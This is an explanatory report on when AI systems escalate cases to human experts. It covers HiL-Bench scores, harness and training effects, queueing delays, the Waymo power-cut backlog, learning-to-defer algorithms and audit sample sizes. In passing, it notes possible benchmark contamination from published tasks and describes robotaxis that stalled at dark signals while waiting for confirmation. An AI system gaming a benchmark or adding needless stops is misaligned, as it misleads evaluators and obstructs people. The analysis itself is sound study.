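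Models have improved greatly since then. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scored highest on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. The margins of error are more than four points, so none of these three is clearly ahead. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3.

The ranking's metric is unlabeled, but it is almost certainly pass@3. GPT-5.4 scores 9.7 in the ranking, which is close to its combined pass@3 of 9% in the paper and far from its Ask-F1 of 34%. Most of the scores also work out to a whole number of tasks (79.67% of 300 is 239).

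Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 in the current ranking, although the older commentary beside it gives the model a pass@3 of 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score also rose by about 15 points between the paper and the ranking, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Scale Labs doesn't explain the differences, but it may have rerun some models with different settings. Comparing scores within the current ranking is safest, and the best score there is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6.

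When it has to ask for missing details, Muse Wonder now solves about as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 solved in spring with every detail supplied (80% across the two kinds of task). It must therefore be asking about most of the missing details. The ranking does not show how many needless questions it asks, because pass@3 does not penalize them. Allowing three attempts per task also raises every model's score. A pass@3 of 79.7% is compatible with an average single-attempt success rate of 41% to 80%, and a deployed agent usually gets only one attempt.

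An independent test would also be useful. Scale has published 200 of the 300 tasks, so developers could have trained newer models on them, deliberately or not. Meta also has a financial interest in Scale, which runs the ranking. It bought a 49% nonvoting stake in the company in June 2025 (Fortune, 2026) and hired Scale's chief executive to lead its AI work. Neither fact shows that the scores are wrong, and models from several other companies have also improved greatly.

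A model can program well and still ask poor questions. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% and Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a software benchmark with no information deliberately left out of its tasks. On HiL-Bench they score 57.0% and 62.0%. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and surrounding software, so the drop in scores is only a rough guide to how much poor questions lower these models' performance.

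A model that rarely guesses at facts doesn't necessarily ask good questions either. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed far less often than Claude Opus 5.5 on AA-Omniscience but scored lower on HiL-Bench, at 50.3% against 59.0%. In a factual question, the information needed is obvious, but in a long task the model may never detect that it has made an assumption.

### Changing how often an agent asks

How often an agent asks for help also depends on its harness, the software that surrounds the model and supplies its tools and standing instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in deployed coding products. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, solved 3%. Both models had solved more than a quarter in HiL-Bench's usual, simpler harness. One reason for the drop is that some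 of these products discourage or block questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code.

The researchers then added guidance on when and how to ask, firmer instructions, and another tool for reaching a person. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Codex improved most when it was told that it must ask or fail the task, which raised its average from 0.5 questions to 4.7. The same wording added only 0.9 questions for Claude Code. Closing a loophole that let an agent skip a question whenever it believed the answer was in the codebase had a larger effect on Claude Code, but none on Codex.

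A company therefore can't copy instructions from one product to another and expect the same behaviour, or assume that wording which works on HiL-Bench will work on its own queries. Every HiL-Bench task has several gaps, so "you must ask" is always good advice there. In an office where most requests are complete, the same instruction could cause many needless escalations. HiL-Bench can't measure this problem because it has no complete tasks.

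Developers can also train a model to ask for help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many approaches, and training strengthens the ones that earn the most reward. The model received 0.3 points for each question that identified a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

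These numbers imply an escalation threshold. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new gap adds 0.3 points plus 0.25 from the final reward, or 0.55 in total, while a miss subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new gap is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. A developer whose experts are short of time could raise the penalty for a miss, which would train the model to ask only when it has a better chance of finding a gap.

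In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that training raised the model's Ask-F1 by 28 points on database queries and 17 on software changes, and that the model solved more tasks. Training on either kind of task alone also improved its questions on the other. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. That may be right, but each test used only 30 tasks that the model had not trained on, and both sets came from the same process. The model could instead have learned that tasks of this kind always have a few gaps and that asking usually helps. A test that included some tasks with no missing information would help to separate the two explanations.

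### An expert who is never wrong

All the HiL-Bench results depend on a simulated person who knows the answer to every planted gap. When ask_human recognises a question, it returns the exact detail the agent needs. It never gives the wrong policy, and its answers never conflict. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the recorded human decision as the correct answer, so the people in their experiment are never wrong either.

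An agent can therefore score very well on these tests by accepting every answer it gets. The tests don't measure whether it would notice that an expert's answer contradicts the code in front of it, or whether it would ask again after a vague reply. Reinforcement learning with ask_human gives a model no practice at either. It might also teach the model to trust people too readily, though the researchers did not test for this.

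In other ways, ask_human is less helpful than a real colleague. It rejects broad questions, where a person might ask which part the agent meant, and it resolves at most one gap per question even if the agent asks about two. In a validation test, it recognised 91% of the questions that human annotators considered relevant, so it rejects some relevant ones. The same agents might therefore do better on some tasks with real experts.

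Real experts also take time to reply, whereas ask_human returns answers immediately, however many agents are using it. Ask-F1 applies the same penalty to an irrelevant question whether the expert is idle or has forty other cases waiting.

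## What happens when experts cannot keep up with the queue?

The cost rules so far assign a fixed cost to each review, which is reasonable while an expert is free to take the next case. Once cases have to queue, each escalation also delays the cases behind it, and the delay grows very quickly as the team nears full capacity.

### Why delay grows so fast

Suppose a team can clear 100 cases an hour. The simplest queue model treats the team as a single server, with cases that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. As long as arrivals stay below capacity, the average time from a case's arrival to its answer is:

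**mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)**

| Arrivals per hour | Mean time to an answer | Average number of cases waiting or under review | Total delay from one more case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 minutes | 4 | 15 minutes |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 19 | 4 hours |
| 99 | 60 minutes | 99 | 100 hours |

The last column adds up the extra case's own time and the time it costs everyone else, at the margin.

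Delay grows this way because experts can't save idle time from a quiet spell for a busy one. If ten extra cases arrive together, a team that receives 80 cases an hour and has time for 20 more catches up in about 30 minutes. At 99 arrivals an hour, the same team takes about ten hours.

The single server is a simplification. If the team is ten people who each need six minutes per case, the mean time per case, including the wait, is about 7 minutes at 80 arrivals an hour and 64 minutes at 99. Each review takes longer than in the single-server model, but near capacity almost all of the time is still waiting.

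Four needless escalations an hour raise the mean time from 3 minutes to 3.75 for a team already getting 80 cases an hour, and from 12 minutes to 60 for a team already getting 95.

The best escalation threshold also falls as arrivals increase. In the earlier example, a review costs 2, an error costs 20 and the expert is always right. If each hour of delay costs 1, the threshold falls from 90% with no queue to about 89% at 80 arrivals and 70% at 95. At 99 arrivals, one more escalation would cost more than the error it might prevent.

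### When every copy is unsure at once

Now suppose that 300 requests arrive in one hour. The team clears 100 and leaves 200 waiting. If arrivals then return to 80 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 20 an hour and takes ten hours to clear. About 800 ordinary cases arrive in that time and, if the team works in order of arrival, they wait an hour on average because of the earlier surge. If arrivals returned to 95 an hour instead, the backlog would take 40 hours to clear.

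Hiring enough people to handle 300 requests an hour would prevent the backlog, but they would be idle 73% of the time on a normal day. Reserve staff are cheaper, and if they double the team's capacity as soon as the surge ends, the backlog clears in an hour and 40 minutes.

The queue formula assumes that cases arrive independently. Independent arrivals that average 80 an hour would nearly always total between 60 and 100, and would practically never reach 300. Surges happen because the copies of an AI system share the same training and threshold. If a tax authority changes a form overnight, every conversation about that form can fall below the threshold on the same morning. A staffing plan based on average demand does not account for such surges.

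### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's remote staff faced a surge of this kind in December 2025. Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Markey describes how the service normally works. A car requests advice when it encounters an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Software matches the request to a free agent with the right certification, who sends advice and then returns to a shared pool. Answers take seconds on average, and the car resolves most requests itself before an answer arrives.

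Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives 70 as the number Waymo employs, but keeping 70 on duty around the clock takes roughly 300 full-time people. We don't know how close these agents usually are to capacity, because all seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey's office refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

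On Saturday 20 December, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission:

- Some signals were dark from noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
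- At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended rides and sped up the work of parking cars or recalling them to depots.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that the spike in requests created a backlog. The company has not said how many requests there were or how long the answers took. A rough calculation shows how easily a backlog could form. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. If 70 of them, or about one in twelve, had needed an agent at the same moment, they would have occupied every agent on a shift of the size Waymo reported in February, leaving none for its other cities.

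Waymo reported in its filing 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that night, by at most 829 cars. The most widely repeated figure, more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, is therefore wrong, though KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both reported it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Over 96% of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, which leaves about 60 that ended with someone retrieving the car. That fits the 62 retrievals Waymo reported to KQED and the 63 that SFCTA counted.

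Even a small number of stuck cars did harm. According to SFCTA, at least three hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and stuck cars also blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's hotline for emergency crews had a queue too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one spent 53 minutes on hold.

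Stopped cars also blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote service treats each car as a separate problem. Handling requests in the order they arrive works poorly when a car late in the queue is blocking cars with earlier requests.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. By Waymo's own account, the cars' rules were partly responsible. The company had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars, and was still using them. Unnecessary checks cause few problems when agents are idle, so the rule probably looked harmless before the outage. The outage itself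 was not especially unusual. "California loses power all the time," Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Axios (2025) in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so they send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March, its representatives described a triage system for operational problems, more training for hotline staff and better staffing during major incidents. They could not say how many people the company had added. From July 2026, a state law required driverless-car companies to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

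The alert gives managers time to act in any surge of dead-signal requests. Marking a blackout reduces requests by letting cars decide more cases alone, which is safe only if they decide well. Police officers may be directing traffic at a dark intersection, as they were in December. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because of how they handled manually controlled intersections.

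Both measures are also specific to power cuts, and the next surge may have another cause. In the same month, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Koopman suggested in Axios that Waymo rehearse mock disasters with city officials, which would test the whole response and not just one trigger.

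### Giving each expert a limit

Researchers began studying limits on expert capacity fairly late. Most early methods for learning to defer choose the best decision-maker for each case, so an expert who is better than everyone else gets every case. Adding a penalty for using each expert's time reduces this on average, but a fixed penalty can't adjust when an expert is off sick.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) set a separate workload limit for each person. Their fraud-alert system uses one model to estimate the probability of fraud and another to estimate how likely each analyst is to judge a given alert correctly. An optimiser then divides up a whole batch of alerts to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's limit. Managers can change the limits from day to day without retraining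 either model.

Assigning a batch of cases together can work better than assigning them one at a time, because the best expert for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Ana is right on 95% of stolen-card alerts and 90% of hijacked-account alerts, while Ben is right on 90% of stolen-card alerts and 60% of hijacked-account alerts. Each has time for one alert. If the stolen-card alert comes first and goes to Ana, Ben gets the hijacked account, and they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. Giving Ana the hijacked account and Ben the stolen card raises the average to 1.80.

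Alves and colleagues report an average 8.4% reduction in the cost of errors with teams of nine simulated analysts. They also train the fraud model on every case, including those that people usually handle, so that it can still handle those cases when staff are missing. Their method limits how many cases each person gets but does not account for how long a case waits.

### Deciding what joins the queue

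*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) presents a model of social media moderation centered on the wait for human review. It cites figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. In the model, the AI decides at once whether a new post stays up, and that decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it. The system must then choose which posts to add to the review queue and which waiting post a reviewer sees next.

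Platforms typically set two fixed thresholds for the AI's estimate of harm and send human reviewers the borderline posts that fall between them. Lykouris and Weng argue that this selects some of the wrong posts. For example, one type of post might be equally likely to do 0.1 units of harm or 0.1 units of good per hour. It is borderline, but the expected loss from a wrong decision is only 0.05 units an hour. Another type might do 1 unit of good per hour 90% of the time and 5 units of harm the other 10%. The AI leaves it up because it is beneficial on average, but the expected loss is 0.5 units an hour, so reviewing it is worth ten times as much as reviewing the first type.

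Fixed thresholds also ignore the queue. Lykouris and Weng's rule compares the loss a review could avoid with the congestion it would add:

**admit when weight × hourly loss × lifetime > number of similar posts already waiting**

If posts stay in circulation for 100 hours and the weight is 1, the system admits the first type only while fewer than 5 are waiting, and the second while fewer than 50 are. In a surge, the system stops admitting trivial cases first, without anyone changing a setting. Reviewers then take their next post from the type with the longest queue, after adjusting for how quickly people can review each type.

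Lykouris and Weng prove that the extra loss under this rule, compared with an idealised benchmark, grows at most with the square root of the posts' lifetime. If posts circulate four times as long, the bound doubles. Sending all posts or no posts to people can produce a loss that grows in direct proportion to the lifetime, which would quadruple in the same case.

They also give an example in which average capacity doesn't show whether reviews will be timely. There are enough reviewers for every post, but all the posts arrive in the first half of a period and all the reviewers in the second, so each review comes after people have stopped looking at the post.

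In later work on language models, Saketos and colleagues likewise prove that the best escalation threshold depends on the current backlog. Both models assume that experts are always right, which is doubtful for a team that has been working through a backlog for ten hours, since attention tends to fall in long sessions.

### Wait, answer anyway or refuse

When the queue is full, a system can hold the case, send out the AI's answer unchecked, or decline to act.

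Waiting for an expert means that an expert still decides the case, and it works well when an overnight delay does little harm, as with a question about next year's parental leave. It is a bad default when the delay itself causes damage. For example, a driverless car that stops in an intersection until someone answers blocks the road, even if the rule that made it stop was meant to be cautious.

Answering without waiting for an expert avoids the delay, but nearly half of the unchecked drafts in the first worked example were wrong. Those drafts were a typical mix of the escalated cases, so releasing the drafts with the highest confidence first, or those where a mistake would do the least harm, should do better. It also helps greatly if someone can undo the answer later. A reviewer can remove a post the next day, for example, while a payment to a fraudster is much harder to get back.

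Refusing is the safest choice when an action cannot be undone. A chatbot can easily refuse and tell the customer to call in the morning, but a moving vehicle needs somewhere safe to stop. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of Aurora's driverless trucks pulling off the freeway. This works only if the truck can find its way off without the requested help.

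An operator can also refuse new work before the queue is full, as Waymo did when it suspended rides. In the earlier surge of 300 requests an hour, a company that cuts demand back to its normal level after 30 minutes has 100 cases waiting and needs five hours to clear them. If it takes two hours to react, it has 400 cases waiting and needs 20 hours.

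## How much can a system learn from the few cases experts check?

A system usually finds out whether a draft answer was right only when it escalates the case and an expert reviews it. This selective feedback leaves the system with the least evidence about the answers it rates most likely to be right. In the first worked example, experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's answers, about half of them wrong, but those reviews provide very little evidence about the other 9,000.

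The evidence can also arrive late, because the system can learn from a review only after an expert finishes it. Lykouris and Weng point out that the system's own escalations cause this delay.

### How a lucky start becomes permanent

Suppose a system should escalate whenever the AI's accuracy is below 75%. At one confidence level the AI is right only 60% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. The system escalates the first five queries at that level and estimates the AI's accuracy as the share of drafts that were correct. About one time in three, at least four of the five drafts are right, so the estimate is 80% or 100%. The system then stops escalating queries at that level, so it gets no more reviews and the estimate never changes. About 400 of the next 1,000 answers at that level are wrong, though the estimate implies at most 200.

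Only overestimates of the AI's accuracy persist, because underestimates lead to more expert reviews, which correct them. For example, if the AI is right 90% of the time but only three of its first five drafts are correct, the system keeps escalating, experts keep reviewing, and the estimate rises towards 90%.

Saketos and colleagues tested a greedy system, which acts on the average of its reviews so far without allowing for uncertainty. They ran it 100 times on competition maths problems, with a very small language model, 100,000 queries per run, and an answer key in place of the expert. They measured regret, the extra loss compared with a policy given the AI's accuracy at every confidence level from the start. Counting each wrong answer as 1, regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across runs that differed only by chance. The runs that escalated least tended to have the most regret. An operator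 sees only one run, and a bad one looks fine because it has few escalations and a short queue.

### How many reviews are enough?

The number of randomly chosen reviews needed to estimate an accuracy p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

**reviews = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²**

For an accuracy near 95% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 1,825. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to about 7,300.

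Rare errors take even more reviews to measure. To show with 95% confidence that an AI's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, experts would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, about 5% of samples of that size would contain no errors. If the experts find one error, they need about 4,750 reviews in total.

These figures are for one group of answers, and a system with a good average can still do badly on some groups. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% in individual categories. Each of the 28 categories had only 81 notes, so the 58% could be off by about 11 points, and a category with perfect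 agreement could still have an error rate of 3.6%.

### What a random audit buys

A random audit of 1% of the 9,000 accepted answers gives 90 reviews a day. At that rate, estimating accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 20 days. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher takes about 33 days, if reviewers find no errors.

A random audit avoids this problem because it selects cases by chance, so it keeps reviewing answers even at confidence levels that look perfectly safe. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 daily answers come from the unlucky level above, where the AI is right 60% of the time. The audit reviews about ten of them a day. After a week, about 28 of the 70 reviewed answers will have been wrong, which is enough to show that the level's accuracy is below 75%.

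Audits do very little for today's users. In the worked example, 90 reviews would catch about three of the 320 missed errors. If a review costs 2 and an error costs 20, the audit costs 180 a day and saves about 60, provided someone can still correct the answers. The remaining 120 is the net cost of the information the audit provides. Audits are easy to schedule because the answers have already gone out, so experts can review them when they are less busy.

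Each review can reveal more if sampling focuses on the categories where the system is weak. In the clinical-notes test, an adaptive auditor learned to do this and exposed the pipeline's shortcomings with fewer samples than every other method except one that was told in advance where the problems were. An overall error rate calculated from such uneven samples has to be corrected for the unevenness, and every answer must have a known chance of selection above zero.

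Good AI judges can also reduce the number of human labels needed. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines their scores with random human audits of 5% to 15% of items. Its estimates stayed valid when the judges were biased or tended to make the same mistakes, because validity comes from the audits. "Anytime-valid" means that the operator can check the results every day and stop whenever they seem clear. With the simple formula above, an operator who did this would be wrong more than 5% of the time.

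Lykouris and Weng's ordinary rule for choosing which posts to review doesn't account for how a label could help the system classify later posts. Their learning version therefore also selects posts of types that the system can't yet classify confidently. It allows only one of these posts in the review queue at a time, and gives it priority, so that the extra reviews don't take up too much of the reviewers' time.

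### Escalating until the evidence is in

Saketos and colleagues designed KL-PBD, a method that avoids being misled by a lucky start without using random audits. It uses worst-case estimates for any confidence level on which it has little evidence.

In the experiments, the AI answers each query 20 times, and the number of answers that agree determines one of 21 confidence levels. The system sees only this level when it decides whether to accept the answer or add the query to an expert queue, which holds at most eight cases. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each case in the queue. In the main experiments, the experts finish a case in 35% of rounds.

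If the system knew the AI's accuracy, h, at each level, the best rule would be the earlier cost comparison with a congestion cost added:

**escalate when (1 − h) × error cost > review cost + congestion cost**

The method works backwards from the last query to calculate the congestion cost, which is the expected future cost of one more case in the queue. A longer backlog raises this cost and so lowers the accuracy threshold. With these costs, the threshold would be 75% without a queue, but in the model it never exceeds 69.4%.

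Since the system does not know h, KL-PBD uses the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the reviews. Formally, this is the smallest q for which

**N × kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T**

Here N is the number of finished reviews at that level, ĥ is the share of drafts that were right, and T is the total number of queries the system will handle. The function kl, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly an accuracy of q would fit a record of ĥ. With 100,000 queries, the pessimistic estimate is 25% after ten correct drafts out of ten and 50% after twenty out of twenty, while a greedy system would estimate 100% after the first correct draft.

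The table shows how many reviews a level needs before KL-PBD stops escalating it, if the threshold stays at 69.4%. The last column gives the total loss from those needless escalations, measured in wrong answers.

| Share of drafts right | Reviews needed | Cost of needless escalations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39 | 12 |
| 90% | 115 | 24 |
| 80% | 490 | 52 |
| 75% | 1,840 | 102 |

Levels near the threshold need far more reviews, but each needless escalation there loses little because accepting and escalating are almost equally good. Halving a level's distance from the threshold roughly quadruples the reviews it needs and halves the loss from each, so the total loss roughly doubles.

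### What the regret bounds promise

The same trade-off appears in the method's first guarantee. If every confidence level's accuracy differs from the possible thresholds by at least γ, regret is at most on the order of K log T / γ, where K is the number of confidence levels and T is the number of queries. Each tenfold increase in queries adds about the same amount to this bound. Without that assumption, regret is at most on the order of √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of queries then doubles the bound on total regret, so the bound on average regret per query halves.

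Saketos and colleagues also prove nearly matching lower bounds. Any method that does well across all problems of this kind must have regret that grows with log T and, for small gaps, with 1/γ. In the worst case, no method can improve on √(KT) by more than constant and logarithmic factors. A better algorithm can still reduce regret within these limits. KL-PBD+, a less cautious version, cut it by up to a factor of four in the main experiments. But an operator who wants regret to grow more slowly needs another source of labels, such as complaints or later outcomes.

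A system can have low regret and still make many errors, because the ideal policy it is compared with sees the same confidence levels. If those levels carry little information, the ideal policy does badly too. This nearly happened on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the best model tested was right only 79% of the time.

### What happens with slower experts

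The researchers used MedMCQA to test how the experts' speed affects learning. They ran 24 simulations of 50,000 queries each for every speed. The table gives the average regret.

| Method | Experts finish a case in 20% of rounds | 50% of rounds | Every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 66 | 70 | 113 |
| Similar caution, ignores the queue | 10,060 | 2,680 | 158 |
| Greedy | 596 | 1,789 | 2,584 |
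| Takes the agreement score at face value | 532 | 1,767 | 2,511 |

Ignoring the queue does almost no harm when experts keep up, but it is disastrous when they fall behind. The last two methods instead do poorly when experts are fast, because they fail to escalate many of the extra cases that become worth escalating.

Learning from expert checks can initially do worse than taking a model's agreement score at face value. On the competition maths problems, the smallest model's score was already close to its true accuracy. Taking the score at face value gave a regret of 102 after 100,000 queries, compared with 115 for KL-PBD+ and 299 for KL-PBD. By 200,000 queries, KL-PBD+ had the lower regret, at 138 compared with 204 for taking the score at face value. An operator with a well-calibrated model and modest traffic might reasonably skip the learning and just run audits.

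The experiments used answer keys in place of doctors, and the models had at most four billion parameters, so the results are evidence about the learning rule and not about medical review.

### Known costs and a stable stream

KL-PBD would count a wrong expert answer as correct when it estimates accuracy. The operator must also enter the costs, and no number of expert reviews will reveal a mistake in them. If an error costs 2 and the operator enters 1, the highest threshold should be about 85%, but the system uses 69.4%. It will then learn to accept answers that it should escalate.

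The guarantees also require each query to be an independent draw from the same mix of queries. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) shows why some assumption like this is necessary. It represents each query as a point in space, with similar queries close together. Its most cautious method answers only when a new query lies between earlier ones that all received the same answer from an expert. If each answer covers a region without dents or holes, this method never makes a mistake, and it needs the expert less and less often.

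Now suppose an adversary picks the queries, and the right answer is "yes" below some unknown point on a line and "no" above it. The adversary always asks about the middle of the stretch that is still uncertain. The system must pay the expert nearly every time or keep guessing with a substantial chance of error, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of queries. People who try to get banned posts past a moderation system are adversaries, though ordinary customers are not.

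Even with a stable stream, the cautious method needs a huge number of queries when the space has many dimensions, as language-model representations do. Réveillard and colleagues therefore add a setting that lets the method guess more often, but it no longer guarantees that the method makes no mistakes.

An operator may prefer to set a fixed limit on errors rather than a penalty for each one. Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, consider a hospital that can either test a patient for a disease or predict the result from symptoms. The share of wrong predictions must stay below a set limit throughout, with high probability. Over T patients, their method needs only on the order of √T more tests than a policy that had full information from the start.

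It avoids the trap by assuming that risk changes with symptoms along a particular curve, the logistic function. The hospital always tests borderline patients, then uses their results and the curve to estimate risk for the clear-cut patients it doesn't test. This is very efficient if the curve is right. But if a new variant of the disease stops causing fever, the hospital may confidently send infected patients home without a test, and only a random audit would be sure to include some of them.

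### Experts who come and go

Experts can also join, leave, and get better or worse over time, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026). Unlike KL-PBD, the system in this paper gets feedback on whether its own answers were right, which makes its job easier in that respect. But it gets no feedback on the options it didn't choose, so it still has to explore.

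The algorithm sometimes picks at random among all possible answers and all available experts. In the version with the general guarantee, the chance of a random pick is 10% at the 1,000th query and 1% at the millionth. Regret grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of queries, so the limit quadruples when the number of queries grows eightfold. The limit improves to √T if one option is almost always clearly best. A random pick can mean giving a user a random answer, which would be unacceptable in medicine. A random audit avoids this problem because it leaves the user's answer unchanged until someone has checked it.

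In one experiment, Dang and colleagues built three fixed experts from real people's labels for blurry photographs and added errors so that each was good at different things. Their system reached 65% accuracy, against 61% for a rule that picked an expert at random whenever the AI's confidence was below 50%. The system chose experts well, since the three were right on 58% to 80% of the images it sent them, compared with about 44% overall. But it sent 95% of images to an expert, while the simpler rule sent 55%, so the gain required far more human work.

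The same trap can lead a system to stop consulting a useful expert. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. A system could learn to subtract the bias, but its corrected forecasts are poor while it is still learning, so it may conclude that the source isn't worth the fee and stop asking. The paper's method adds a bonus for sources that might still turn out to be good.

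A new expert may need fewer than 1,825 reviews. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) train one model on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a few past decisions. With about 50 labels per expert, it performed almost as well as a system trained on every expert's full record. However, the experts were simulated to be always right on some kinds of image and always wrong on the rest, which is an easy pattern to recognise. Ramgolam and colleagues also warn that inconsistent labels in the small starting set can badly hurt performance.

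### When old evidence goes out of date

KL-PBD protects against a lucky start but not against later change. Once its pessimistic estimate for a level passes the highest possible threshold, it never escalates that level again. If the AI's accuracy there falls from 95% to 50% the next month, the system won't detect the drop. KL-PBD+ rechecks such levels, but at intervals that grow very quickly. At a threshold of 69.4%, a level with ten correct reviews out of ten gets another review after about 380 queries in total, and one with twenty out of twenty gets another after about 30,000.

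As random audits add new evidence, the operator has to decide how much of the old evidence to keep. Suppose accuracy falls overnight from 95% to 90%, with 90 audits a day. An average over the last 20 days has a margin of error of about one point and takes four days to fall by that much, during which users receive about 1,800 extra wrong answers. An average over the last five days has a margin of two points but falls by that much in two days. Other methods gradually reduce the weight of old audits, or discard them all when a statistical test detects a change.

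When the operator replaces the model, reviews of the old model's answers don't measure the new model's accuracy. The experts' own answers may still be useful, because the operator can run the same queries through the new model and compare its answers with theirs. Queries from random audits are best for this, because escalated queries are mostly ones that were difficult for the old model, and the new model may fail on different ones.

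If the facts or the policy change, the stored answers may be wrong too. A topic that makes up 2% of accepted answers gets fewer than two audits a day, so waiting for the audits would take far too long. Escalating every question on that topic for one day would produce about 180 reviews, the same number that random audits of the topic would produce in 100 days.

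## What happens when the experts' answers are wrong or inconsistent?

Most of the methods so far treat the expert's answer as correct. Real experts make random mistakes, have consistent biases, disagree where no single answer is right, and get better or worse over time. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias or settle a disagreement about standards.

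### Random mistakes

Suppose an expert answers yes/no questions and gets a random fraction r of them wrong. If the AI's true error rate is e and its mistakes are independent of the expert's, the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

**disagreement = r + e × (1 − 2r)**

If the expert is wrong at random on 10% of cases (r = 10%), an AI that is never wrong disagrees with the expert on 10% of cases, one that is wrong 5% of the time on 14%, and one that is wrong 20% of the time on 26%. The more accurate AI still disagrees with the expert less often, a result that *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) credits to Angluin and Laird, who introduced this model of label noise in 1988. Given enough labels, random mistakes therefore don't change which of two AIs ranks higher.

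The experts' errors do make the gap between the last two AIs harder to see, shrinking it from 15 points to 12. Every difference is multiplied by 1 − 2r, where r is the experts' error rate, so the number of labels the standard learning guarantee requires is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2r)².

| Share of labels wrong | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.25 times |
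| 40% | 25 times |
| 50% | no number is enough |

Measuring a low error rate is harder still, because the expert's mistakes outnumber the AI's. Measuring an accuracy near 95% to within one percentage point takes about 1,825 reviews if the expert is always right, and about 7,200 if the expert is wrong 10% of the time.

The operator also has to know r, the expert's error rate. When the AI and the expert disagree on 14% of cases, the AI's error rate is 5% if the expert's is 10%, about 7% if the expert's is 8%, and under 3% if the expert's is 12%. One way to estimate r is to slip some cases with known answers into the expert's queue.

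### When the AI is better than the expert

Take an AI that is right 95% of the time and an expert who is right 90% of the time, again with independent mistakes on yes/no questions. In 1,000 cases, they would do this:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 855 | 95 |
| AI wrong | 45 | 5 |

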